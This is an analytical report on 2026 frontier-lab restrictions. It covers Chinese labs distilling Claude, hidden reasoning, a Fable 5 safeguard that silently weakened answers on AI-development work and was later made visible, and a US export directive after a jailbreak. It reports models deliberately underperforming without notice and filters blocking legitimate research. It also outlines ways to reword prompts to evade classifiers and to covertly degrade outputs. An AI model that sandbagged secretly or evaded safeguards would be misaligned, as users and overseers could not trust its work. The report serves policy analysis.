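This is fairly strong evidence that the named labs were involved, but it comes from a competitor that holds the logs. The exact totals are less certain because different labs used the same resellers, and some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accused labs have said little in reply. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same of Z.ai in October.

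Those harmed included the accused labs' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. The forwarded material included internal company documents and working passwords. If the account is accurate, these developers didn't know which model was answering or who had their data. They could have avoided both problems by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, since the forwarding happened on the labs' servers.

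When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it said that distillation was taking place on an industrial scale and that the new model had its strongest protections so far, according to Help Net Security. It also extended a restriction on new API accounts to existing ones.

### How much a copy gains

Distillation can work very well under good conditions. Techzine cites DistilBERT, a 2019 model that Hugging Face researchers trained from Google's BERT. It was 40% smaller than BERT and kept 97% of its performance. But BERT's weights were public, and BERT did much simpler language tasks than Claude does.

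DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives a more relevant comparison of two ways to improve the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. After large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, it solved 47%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. Training on R1's examples therefore brought the model most of the way to R1's score on this test, with less computation than reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning, and answers in a mathematics competition are easy to check. An outsider who sees only part of Claude's reasoning may gain less, especially on long tasks with no single right answer.

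Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected, but it gives no figures. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was more cautious in a White House memo. According to ASIS International, he wrote that foreign companies' distilled products can seem as good as the American originals on some benchmarks while costing far less. A distilled model can match the original on well-known tests and still do worse on unfamiliar work.

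The labs involved keep replacing thousands of banned accounts, so they evidently think the data is worth having. But nobody outside them can say how much of Qwen's or GLM's ability came from Claude. Finding out would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs and comparing the results. The labs also do their own research, so a strong Chinese model is not in itself evidence of copying. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It uses this claim to defend US limits on chip exports, which critics say have failed to slow those labs. Because Anthropic supports the limits, its claim needs independent evidence.

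### The safety argument and the commercial one

The safety argument against distillation is that a copy can have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the lab's servers, so a rival doesn't get them by collecting the model's answers. The student model may learn some of the teacher's refusals if they appear in the training data, but the rival can leave those examples out. If the rival then publishes the weights, nobody can add the safeguards back to every copy.

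Blocking dangerous subjects doesn't fully solve this, because skills carry over from one subject to another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that a student model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also work for attacks. Anthropic makes the same claim about biology and cybersecurity. This is plausible, since anyone who writes an exploit needs to understand software. It also gives the labs a safety reason to protect reasoning on every subject.

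Their main example is GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards. Its staff then switched to another American lab's top model, and to Claude Opus 4.6 mainly for grading, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The Tribune reports that a US government centre later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The case suggests that Fable's filters can protect against copying as well as direct misuse, but that a copier can switch to the least protected lab. It doesn't show how good GLM-5.3 would have been without copying.

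But the safety argument is incomplete, because the danger would be the same if Zhipu had developed these skills on its own and released the same weights. The harm comes from capable models with weak safeguards, so copying matters for safety only to the extent that it produces such models sooner or makes them better.

The commercial argument does not depend on that condition. A lab spends heavily on research, data and computing before it sells any answers, and recovers the money through fees. A rival that learns from those answers avoids much of the spending and can charge less. At the length and prices assumed above, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $27 million, which is a lot for most developers but little for a large technology company that wants a leading model. Techzine traces the change in attitude to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like OpenAI's o1 and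 investors began to wonder whether advanced AI would become cheap and common.

Protecting that income arguably benefits the public too, because without it companies would have less reason to pay for the next model. But cheap copies benefit developers, who get similar abilities at lower prices, often with weights they can download.

### Hidden reasoning

Labs now hide most of a model's reasoning from customers. Claude returns a summary, and the full version stays encrypted or on Anthropic's servers. A developer whose coding agent deletes the wrong file can read the summary and the commands the agent ran, but can't check each step that led to the mistake. People who study how models reason are even worse off, because the summary may leave out what they want to examine.

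Anthropic has gone further with preserved thinking, a feature it introduced with Fable 5.1. In multi-turn conversations, it prevents developers from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because distillers used such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning. But honest developers also edit earlier messages, perhaps to shorten a long conversation or remove a client's name. Some software that worked with Claude needed changes, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The rule at first applied only to API accounts created since 31 August, but was extended to older accounts with Fable 5.2.

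Anthropic has also stopped older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' reasoning. Only the organisation that made the original request can use Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning. Developers who switch models mid-job, or hand an unfinished job to a client with a separate account, presumably have to continue without the earlier reasoning.

Anthropic uses two classifiers to detect attempts to extract the model's reasoning. According to The Straits Times, the company says their false-positive rate is below 0.1% and compares their strength to that of its bioweapons filters. The classifiers will still block some legitimate requests, and since 24 September customers may have to pay for those blocked requests.

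Labs could also make the visible text less useful for training by slightly altering it or giving worse answers to suspected copiers. Techzine reports that Fable 5 gives deliberately unhelpful answers in response to distillation attempts and conceals how it reached them. For an honest developer who is wrongly suspected, such an answer is worse than a refusal, because they may spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

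Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that distillers are extracting about 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic measured this on its own platform, without an independent audit, and that attackers may have moved to other providers.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier answer. They succeeded in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test doesn't cover the answers, which customers have to see for the product to be useful. When OpenAI studies how cyber skills pass from one model to another, it uses the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers can see as the baseline. Hiding the reasoning can only prevent a student model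 from learning more than it would from this visible material.

Even if defences cut a copier's useful exchanges by 99%, it may still get enough data. If Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day had been cut to 30,000 useful ones, the company could have collected 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for its small models, in about four weeks. With a 90% cut, it would have needed about three days. A frontier lab may want far more data, but the defences probably only make copying slower and more expensive.

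### Identity, country and ownership

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. A developer in Shanghai or a Chinese-owned design studio in Singapore therefore has no authorised way to buy access, whatever the work is. Resellers offer unauthorised access through networks of accounts, some opened with false identities or stolen cards. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

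Identity checks are the main defence against such networks. If Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, the company can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Anthropic has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because resellers most often used those routes to open fake accounts. Paperwork is a burden for these groups, and free or discounted access matters most to them. Anthropic now bans accounts quickly, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign starts, according to KultureGeek. Fast bans limit the damage but leave little time to find out whether an account belongs to an innocent customer whose key someone has stolen.

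American labs also share information about these networks with each other. Anthropic passes technical details to competitors, cloud companies and the authorities, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes the wider cooperation. Sharing makes sense because a banned copier can go to the next lab. But if one lab bans a developer by mistake, it also raises the risk that other labs will be suspicious of that developer.

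### Terms against competing models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. This can affect companies that aren't trying to copy a chatbot. For example, a company might use Claude to label 50,000 customer emails, then train a small open-weight model to sort new ones. The small model does this one task at a fraction of the price and keeps the emails on the company's own machines. It replaces some of the company's purchases from Anthropic, though it is hardly a rival to Claude. A start-up that wants to sell its small model to others can be less sure that the terms allow it, and may need a lawyer or the lab's written permission.

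The prohibition applies no matter how safe the competing model would be, so a rival that adds excellent filters still breaks the terms. That makes it far too broad as a safety measure, but it is what a company would write to protect its investment.

### The Cursor dispute

Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several labs while they write code. SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, bought Cursor. OpenAI then announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models and proposed 12 November as the date.

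When Cursor changed hands, its new owner was a competitor of OpenAI that might see how customers used OpenAI's models and would profit from the sales. The users were no more dangerous than before, since they were the same programmers sending the same kinds of request. OpenAI could reasonably worry that the new owner would train Grok on the traffic, but a contract and an audit might deal with that. The proposed cut-off was also 76 days after the announcement, which would be a strange delay if the danger were urgent.

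Developers who relied on OpenAI's models inside Cursor had to plan for another model or another editor, though they had broken no rule. A cut-off on these terms would leave OpenAI's models available elsewhere, so they would lose less than under a ban. It would still make a tool that offers many labs' models less dependable, because each lab can withdraw its models when the tool's owner becomes a rival.

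### Capacity and flat-rate subscriptions

Every answer a model gives uses time on expensive chips, and a lab that doesn't have enough chips has to ration that time. Anthropic's June plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and sell subscribers credits for it was a way to ration the model by price, regardless of how people used it.

Subscribers pay the same whether they ask five questions a day or run an agent all night. An agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 500,000 in a day would cost $100 at Fable 5.2's API prices, or about $3,000 a month, far more than a personal subscription. Outside tools that sign in with a subscriber's account make such use easy, so Anthropic has restricted them and directs heavy users to the API.

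A shortage of capacity would justify a limit on tokens, whichever program sends them. A rule aimed at outside tools also gives the lab's own coding program an advantage unrelated to quality. The lab may have a technical reason for the rule if its own program wastes less computing, but then it could count the extra computing against the subscriber's allowance. Developers who prefer another tool have to change programs or pay by the token.

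Copiers also use up capacity. The Tribune reports that Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, along with significant revenue. That loss matters to a commercial company, but Anthropic might gladly accept it to protect future sales, especially while computers are scarce and other paying customers are waiting.

### Telling the motives apart

Labs rarely say that a restriction is there to protect their income. But different motives lead to different patterns:

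- If safety is the reason, limits should follow measured danger, loosen as filters improve, and make exceptions for people who prove they can be trusted.
- If competition is the reason, limits should follow rivalry. They should apply to harmless work as well and change when a customer is sold to a competitor.
- If capacity is the reason, limits should follow the amount of use and relax when the lab gets more computers.

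Safety explains the cyber and biology filters better than it explains the other restrictions. The filters cover subjects in which a model could help with serious harm, they cost the labs sales, and vetted customers can get past many of them. Anthropic has also reduced the number of blocks with each version since June, but this is weaker evidence of a safety motive than the original decision to block paying users, because pleasing customers is also good for business.

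Competition would explain the Cursor case, and scarce computing capacity would explain Fable's planned removal from subscriptions. The limits on outside tools probably reflect both. The ban on competing models also fits a competitive motive, because a safety rule would at least depend on what safeguards the other model has.

Rivalry alone would not explain the country rule, because it turns away Anthropic's Chinese rivals and also any Chinese-owned shop or factory that will never train a language model. National security explains it better, and so might a wish to stay on good terms with the US government.

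The test can't show whether labs hide reasoning for commercial or safety reasons. They hide it even on harmless subjects, as we would expect if the motive were commercial. But if learning from general reasoning also makes a model better at hacking and biology, a lab that cared only about safety would hide it too. Fable's safeguard against AI development work is ambiguous in the same way. A lab could provide better evidence by licensing another company to distil its model, provided that company kept equivalent safeguards and accepted inspection. If the lab refused those terms at any price, safety would be a poor explanation for its restrictions. An easier test would be whether OpenAI or Anthropic will show full reasoning from old models, whose abilities anyone can now get by downloading other models.

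## The hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against AI development work that differed from the model's other filters. If someone asked for help building a leading language model, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer with no visible sign that it had done so. Researchers protested within hours of the launch on 9 June. Anthropic gave up the secrecy the following evening but kept the restriction.

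### What Anthropic disclosed

The safeguard appeared on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card. It applied to "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's three examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds text to a model in the first main stage of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning.

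Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog before Anthropic revised the card. As with the biology filters, the effect on those few organisations could be much larger than the 0.03% average suggests. A separate figure of 0.05% refers to the weapons filter that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

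Some reports got the details wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction in the model's documentation and that Fable quietly sent requests to a lesser model. According to the system card, which did disclose the restriction, Fable would not switch to another model. The cybersecurity and biology fallbacks were never secret either. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported the day after the launch that Anthropic informed users of them.

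But the disclosure was easy to miss. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that in its launch post, Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered without including AI development, and promised to tell users about every fallback. A customer who read only the post could reasonably have assumed that Fable had no hidden restrictions.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

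Anthropic named three kinds of technique as examples:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives. Software could, for instance, add an instruction to keep the answer general, which the user would not see.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal calculations. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a list v that corresponds to some trait, such as giving detailed answers, and replace the model's own list h with h + αv. The number α sets how strongly the trait changes, and a negative α reduces it.
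- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In one common version, a block of 100 million weights (10,000 by 10,000) gets a correction built from only 160,000 numbers. A lab can switch the correction on for some requests and off for others.

With any of these, Fable would still write a fluent answer. Critics called the measure sabotage, which suggests that Fable would add errors on purpose. Anthropic wrote only that it would limit the model's effectiveness. The difference may not matter much to someone who receives bad training code, because either way they can waste days and expensive computing time before they suspect the model.

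### Why Anthropic restricted AI development

Anthropic's first reason for the limits was that recent models could speed up their own development. It worried that Fable would help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban through the model itself would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

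The same system card contains evidence that the speed-up was still limited. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the company concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller gain could still matter in a close race between labs, but these findings suggest that the safeguard was a precaution against what such models might soon do, supported by much less evidence than the cybersecurity filters.

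After the protests, Anthropic also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. That is a good reason to restrict help with chip design in some countries, but a much weaker reason to restrict a pretraining project at an American university.

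A commercial motive is hard to rule out. Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card, and they would protect the company's lead even if the safety risk turned out to be small.

### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

Anthropic gave a separate reason for keeping the limits hidden, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

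Suppose an engineer at a rival lab wants help with a training pipeline, and the filter is visible. The engineer could get around it like this:

1. Send the request and see the notice that an older model has taken over.
2. Reword the request, leaving out terms that may have triggered the filter.
3. Repeat until no notice appears, then use the successful wording for the rest of the job.

Software can automate this search. The UK's AISI has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which improves a prompt step by step based on whether a classifier flags each version. To resist it, a lab has to block requests that merely resemble the forbidden ones, which also blocks more harmless work.

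A hidden safeguard makes it much slower to search for a wording that avoids it. If the safeguard lowered the share of coding tasks Fable completes from 80% to 70%, an engineer would need to run about 290 tasks with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With a visible filter, one request per wording is enough. Because a hidden safeguard is harder to test, the lab can restrict fewer of the acceptable requests that resemble forbidden ones.

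Honest users would also need the same hundreds of tests to find out whether the safeguard had affected them. After the safeguard became visible, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 while using Fable to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was still so good that they would not have noticed the change without being told.

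Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Users complain when a visible filter wrongly blocks them, and the lab can use those complaints to improve the filter. Users don't know to report mistakes by a hidden filter, and the lab could widen it without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic could have reviewed flagged requests itself, but nobody else could have checked its claim of very few false positives.

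A determined rival might have learned to recognise the weakened answers anyway. Another commenter expected Chinese labs to manage it within hours, while a third doubted that a lab could spot a weakened answer if it had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research. A few hours seems optimistic, but a large lab can run several hundred tests and has engineers who can judge the results. A small university group often can't do either, so the secrecy may well have worked better against such groups, which Anthropic worried about least, than against large rivals.

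The LessWrong analysis also discusses why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity filters, if secrecy makes a filter harder to beat. The likely reason is that Anthropic already had visible filters for cybersecurity but had not finished a visible filter for AI development. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has led work on open models, thought this was no excuse, and that a company that can't meet its safety targets shouldn't release the model.

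### Spoiled benchmarks and doubtful experiments

Critics worried that the safeguard would stop academics from measuring Fable's performance, according to Understanding AI. For example, a benchmark might have 200 programming tasks, 40 of them on training language models. If Fable could solve 70% of each kind, but the hidden safeguard cut this to 50% on the 40, it would score 66% overall. The tester would underestimate its programming ability and conclude that it is especially bad at AI work. The error would be largest for researchers studying how much models can speed up AI development, because the safeguard applies to exactly what they measure.

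The hidden limits also make experiments harder to interpret. If Fable writes the code for a new training method and the method fails, the researcher can't tell whether the idea or the code was at fault. Even if the safeguard never triggers, the possibility that it did makes every disappointing result suspect.

Engadget reported that researchers also resented paying for a model that didn't do what they expected. At launch, Fable cost about twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Anyone who got a weakened answer paid full price and had no reason to try Opus instead.

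Safety research outside Anthropic was at risk because much of it resembles ordinary model development. Some researchers study how to make models safer during pretraining or how models work internally. The LessWrong analysis reports that almost none of its author's friends in safety research could tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. If Fable does speed up research, this hesitation would have slowed the work that Anthropic most wants others to do.

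Lambert went further, arguing in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned. Fable would have been doing what Anthropic intended, so strictly the fault would lie with the company. But the user would have the same problem as with a model that secretly holds back for its own reasons. Anthropic was aware of the connection. Its system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, and the original version included a footnote to that assessment about models with the hidden safeguard.

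Other critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their reactions:

- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the measure strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while holding others back.
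- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

Neyshabur's example is plausible, though it lies outside the stated target. A team training a language model on genetic sequences needs much of the same software as one training a chatbot, and a filter may not tell them apart. SemiAnalysis, which studies the AI and chip industries, also reported on the targeted subjects, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*.

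### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson said. The new rules were to take effect that week, and Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request in an app | Fable gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
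| Flagged request through the API | Fable gives a weakened answer | The server blocks it, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the reason for the block |
| Anthropic's account of the scope | About 0.03% of traffic | The "vast majority" of AI development unaffected, without a percentage |

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, which fits its own account of the trade-off. A reader of Lambert's newsletter soon reported being blocked after asking why so few researchers had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. One report can't show how often this happened, but the question was not about designing a training system.

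The change removed most of the harm from concealment. In the benchmark example, the tester can now see which 40 answers came from Opus and report Fable's 70% on the other 160 tasks. A researcher whose code fails can check which model wrote it, and a customer can send such work to a cheaper model from the start. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that it was now simple enough to test Fable in his own work and know whether Anthropic was restricting him.

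Trust is harder to restore. Users found out about the first version only because Anthropic published it, and they would have to rely on the company to disclose any future one. Lambert said he had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over an open restriction. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the measure, but other labs may have concluded from the reaction that it is safer to say nothing.

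### The safeguard since June

The filter was still running on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in September, when Anthropic listed it among the three filters with the lowest false-positive rates. That suggests June's problems had eased, though Anthropic gave no rate. The API labels blocked requests of this kind "frontier_llm", which spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026) describes as developing competing models.

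The scope of the AI-development filter in Fable 5.2 is less clear. Anthropic said when it introduced that model in November that it had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Help Net Security reported separate figures for fewer blocks only in those two subjects. Anthropic does not appear to have announced removing the AI-development filter, so it probably still applies. Developers who want to know its current limits have little information beyond the June description and their own blocked requests.

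### Who may do AI research with the best models

The reversal left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another analysis on LessWrong, argues that hiding the measure was a serious mistake but that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motive is partly competitive.

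That defence is reasonable when the limits apply to direct rivals, since no company has to help a competitor replace its product. It is weaker when they apply to academics and nonprofit researchers, who are not trying to sell a chatbot and whose work lets outsiders check the labs' claims.

Howard proposed reversing the rule. The lab with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it that way. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a second lab could use the model to overtake the first, so the frontier would still move, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a lab was keeping its promise. His proposal does point to a weakness in Anthropic's position, which is that a rule that slows only other developers reduces the danger only if Anthropic is more careful than they are.

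Lambert suggested a more modest remedy, a programme that gives vetted AI researchers the model without these safeguards. Anthropic could already do this. Mythos 5 launched without Fable's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. But the verification programmes for Mythos cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, and someone who studies how language models learn fits neither.

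Vetting would work less well for AI research than for cybersecurity, because a trustworthy academic could publish a better training method that every lab could then use, including those with poor safeguards. If Anthropic is mainly worried about the pace of AI development, vetting solves only part of its problem. But people who test models or study how to make them safer mostly don't produce faster training methods, and Anthropic could give them access first.

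## Restrictions ordered or requested by the US government

Labs sometimes restrict their models because the US government orders or asks them to. On 2 June, the president signed an order that made cooperation with the government voluntary. But on 12 June, the day after Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 Sol from the general public at the government's request.

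### The executive order of 2 June

Officials' fear of attacks on critical computer networks had grown since the spring, when Anthropic warned of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. President Trump's response was an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of classified tests, which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". A lab that chooses to take part can then:

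1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to select the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

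Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Officials had 60 days to work out the details, so the scheme did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the order.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving foreign nationals access to them, even those inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. The requirement did not cover Anthropic's other models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this an "is-informed letter", which the government uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

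The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. Its letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the evidence of a jailbreak had so far been verbal. The two accounts are compatible, since the government could name possible misusers in the letter without explaining what Amazon had found.

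What happened beforehand is less clear. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds when they heard about the jailbreak. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the Commerce Department whether it had requested a voluntary pause, what facts it had given Anthropic, and what would persuade it to lift the rule.

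Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, answered some of the criticism at a congressional hearing in July. He said the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the rules did not require it, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for the evaluations. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did agree, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

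### How a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export (a "deemed export"). A Canadian engineer in Chicago would therefore need the same permission as one in Toronto. Anthropic can often tell roughly where a request comes from by its internet address, but it can't determine the user's citizenship that way.

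The API makes the problem harder. Suppose an American company uses Fable to answer customers' questions in its tax software. Anthropic receives every request under the company's key, though the requests come from thousands of people it has never dealt with. To comply, the company would have to check the nationality of everyone who typed a question. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the rule could also apply to automated agents and internal tools if foreign staff used them, even indirectly.

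Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and in its letter the government threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including American customers, because that was the safest way to comply.

The government's power to do this is doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the same department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it. The rules on military intelligence also apply to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive overturned, arguing among other things that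 it exceeded the government's legal authority.

### The dispute over the danger

The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A delay like this can be worthwhile because even a short pause gives defenders time to repair flaws, and the government can end a shutdown at any time but can't undo an attack on a power grid. But a delay helps only if attackers can't get the same abilities elsewhere and defenders can keep working in the meantime. The directive made it harder for defenders to keep working, because it also took Mythos 5 from the vetted partners who were using it for defence.

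Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the directive. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by the Sunday after the shutdown, according to Dawn. The letter described models of Mythos's class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. It said the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, could also do.

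In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Anthropic's Fable could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, which helps attackers but also helps defenders understand what to fix. He said that only Anthropic's Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks that run without human help, and that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and have it find all the security bugs.

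The evidence on Amazon's technique favours Stamos. Anthropic reported that one demonstration in Amazon's material showed how to exploit a flaw, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Stamos also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models don't also pose.

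His argument is less reassuring about future jailbreaks. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so someone who completely defeated Fable's safeguards could get much of what makes Mythos dangerous. Officials who saw one bypass had good reason to ask how far others might go and to test the safeguards urgently. But that concern was a poor reason to withdraw the model from everyone before anyone had shown that a bypass gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

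### How the models came back

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the less filtered model, came back first, probably because officials could list its few users by name, which was impossible for a model sold to the public.

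The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records the same date. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials. Cooperation with the government therefore continued to restrict foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 after the formal order had ended.

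| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Vetted partners | Not released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Everyone, on Anthropic's own services first | A set of US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 9 July | Everyone | A set of US organisations | Public release begins |

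Before Fable returned, Anthropic added the new classifier against Amazon's technique. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its other commitments included quickly telling officials about serious jailbreaks and reserving computing capacity for government tests.

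Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, or at least forced both sides to say where they disagreed. But the labs would be helping to write the standard the government judged them by, so officials would need to test jailbreaks themselves.

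Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a clear and fair process, but it argues that the June directive lacked both such a process and a technical basis.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved list

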